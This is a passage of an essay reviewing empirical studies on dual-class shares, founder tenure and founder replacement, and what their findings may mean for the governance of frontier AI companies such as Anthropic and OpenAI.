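The studies of company age support Bebchuk and Kastiel on two points. The advantage of unequal votes seems to fade as companies age, and few controllers give them up. Cremers and his colleagues themselves support time limits of at least seven years. But their evidence consists of averages, so permanent control could still work well for a few founders with unusually valuable long projects, even if it does not for the average company.

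### Whether extra votes keep founders in their jobs

Adams and Ferreira tested the common belief that unequal voting rights protect chief executives from dismissal. They studied 3,290 companies that went public in the US between 2000 and 2025, 466 of them dual-class, and estimated how long the original chief executive stayed in the job during the first ten years after listing. The estimates include those still in office when the data ended. The average was 6.24 years at dual-class companies and 6.53 at single-class ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

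The tenures of founders with and without extra votes differed by only seven weeks. Both groups stayed about 1.1 years longer than hired chief executives, so extra votes are apparently not the reason founders last longer.

Yifat Aran, Brian Broughman and Elizabeth Pollman reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a smaller sample of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies, each matched with two single-class ones. The median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones. The whole difference arose because the single-class companies were acquired twice as often. In any given year, the chance that a chief executive resigned or was replaced without a sale of the company was 7.0% at dual-class companies and 7.6% at single-class ones.

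This is evidence against the claim that voting rules alone decide who runs a company, but it applies less well to the most powerful founders. In nearly 60% of the dual-class companies that Field and Lowry studied, the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes. Elon Musk has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Adams and Ferreira. Very few founders in their data had been in office long enough to show what happens later, and only 21 were still running a dual-class company eleven years after it listed. Adams and Ferreira also acknowledge that founders can greatly influence decisions without staying in office unusually long.

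### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because they cover companies at different stages. Most startups never reach the stock market. Ewens and Marx cite earlier research on more than 22,000 venture-backed startups, three-quarters of which ended up worth nothing to their owners. If investors replaced the 80 weakest of 100 founders, a study of startups could find that replacement helped, while a study of large listed companies could find that the remaining founders were excellent. Both findings would be correct, but neither would justify replacing one of the 20 best founders or keeping one of the 80 weakest.

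The results also depend on when in a company's life they are measured. Wasserman found no disadvantage to founder control until a startup's third year, and Cremers and his colleagues found no discount for companies with unequal voting rights until the seventh year after listing. Ritter's returns cover only three years, so they end well before that discount appears.

The researchers also define success differently. Ewens and Marx count a startup as successful if it goes public or sells at a good price, which is when its investors can get their money back, while Bennett and her colleagues score how well a company is managed day to day. So a visionary founder could run a disorganized factory and still build a valuable company.

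A founder-led company can also have a high valuation but only ordinary stock returns, because investors who already know that its founder is excellent pay a high price for the shares. The high returns that Fahlenbrach found may mean that investors underestimated founders in the 1990s, a mistake that later investors could have corrected.

An earlier study of listings from 1990 to 1998 found that dual-class companies sold at lower prices from the start, the opposite of what Cremers and his colleagues found. Adams and Ferreira suggest that the results differ partly because fewer dual-class companies in the 1990s were founder-run technology firms, and more were divisions that a parent company had sold to the public.

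### What carries over to AI companies

The finding about employees probably applies best to AI companies. Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, used US Census records to compare staff turnover after founders left. They paid special attention to founders who had died early, since a board can't time a death around the company's performance. More employees left after losing a founder, especially at older and larger startups and among people who had worked with the founder for longer. A dismissal may have different effects from a death, but the finding fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023 and suggests that waiting until a company is bigger does not make the decision to dismiss a founder easier.

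The evidence on replacing founders is harder to apply to AI companies. The median startup in Wasserman's survey had 26 employees and had raised $7 million. Its founder had to give up power to raise more money, whereas Anthropic's founders raised tens of billions of dollars and gained votes. Ewens and Marx's result also depends on finding a better manager. The replacements in their study often came from large technology companies such as IBM and Oracle, but very few people outside the existing AI developers have run a company that trains frontier models.

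The research on age is a reason to watch companies whose founders have no deadline for giving up control. Anthropic's founder share lapses only when enough founders leave, not after a set number of years. If the company followed the average in Cremers and his colleagues' data, unequal voting rights would begin to reduce its value around 2033. But the companies in that data had no equivalent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A deadline would also give more power to public shareholders, who might be less willing than the founders to pay for safety.

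None of these studies can show whether founders or professional managers are safer. Suppose a company releases a model that earns its shareholders $10 billion and causes $30 billion of damage to people who cannot recover their losses. The release would be a success by every financial measure used in these studies. If a founder held the model back, the company would appear to have underperformed by the same measures, and a study might recommend replacing its leader.

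The research therefore supports the first group of critics' claim that professionalization often benefits investors, but it doesn't show whether a company's purpose suffered. It gives the second group reason to doubt that votes alone keep founders in office, but it doesn't show that anyone can stop a founder's dangerous decision. Studying that directly would require records of accidents, delayed releases and overruled safety advice from many developers, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.
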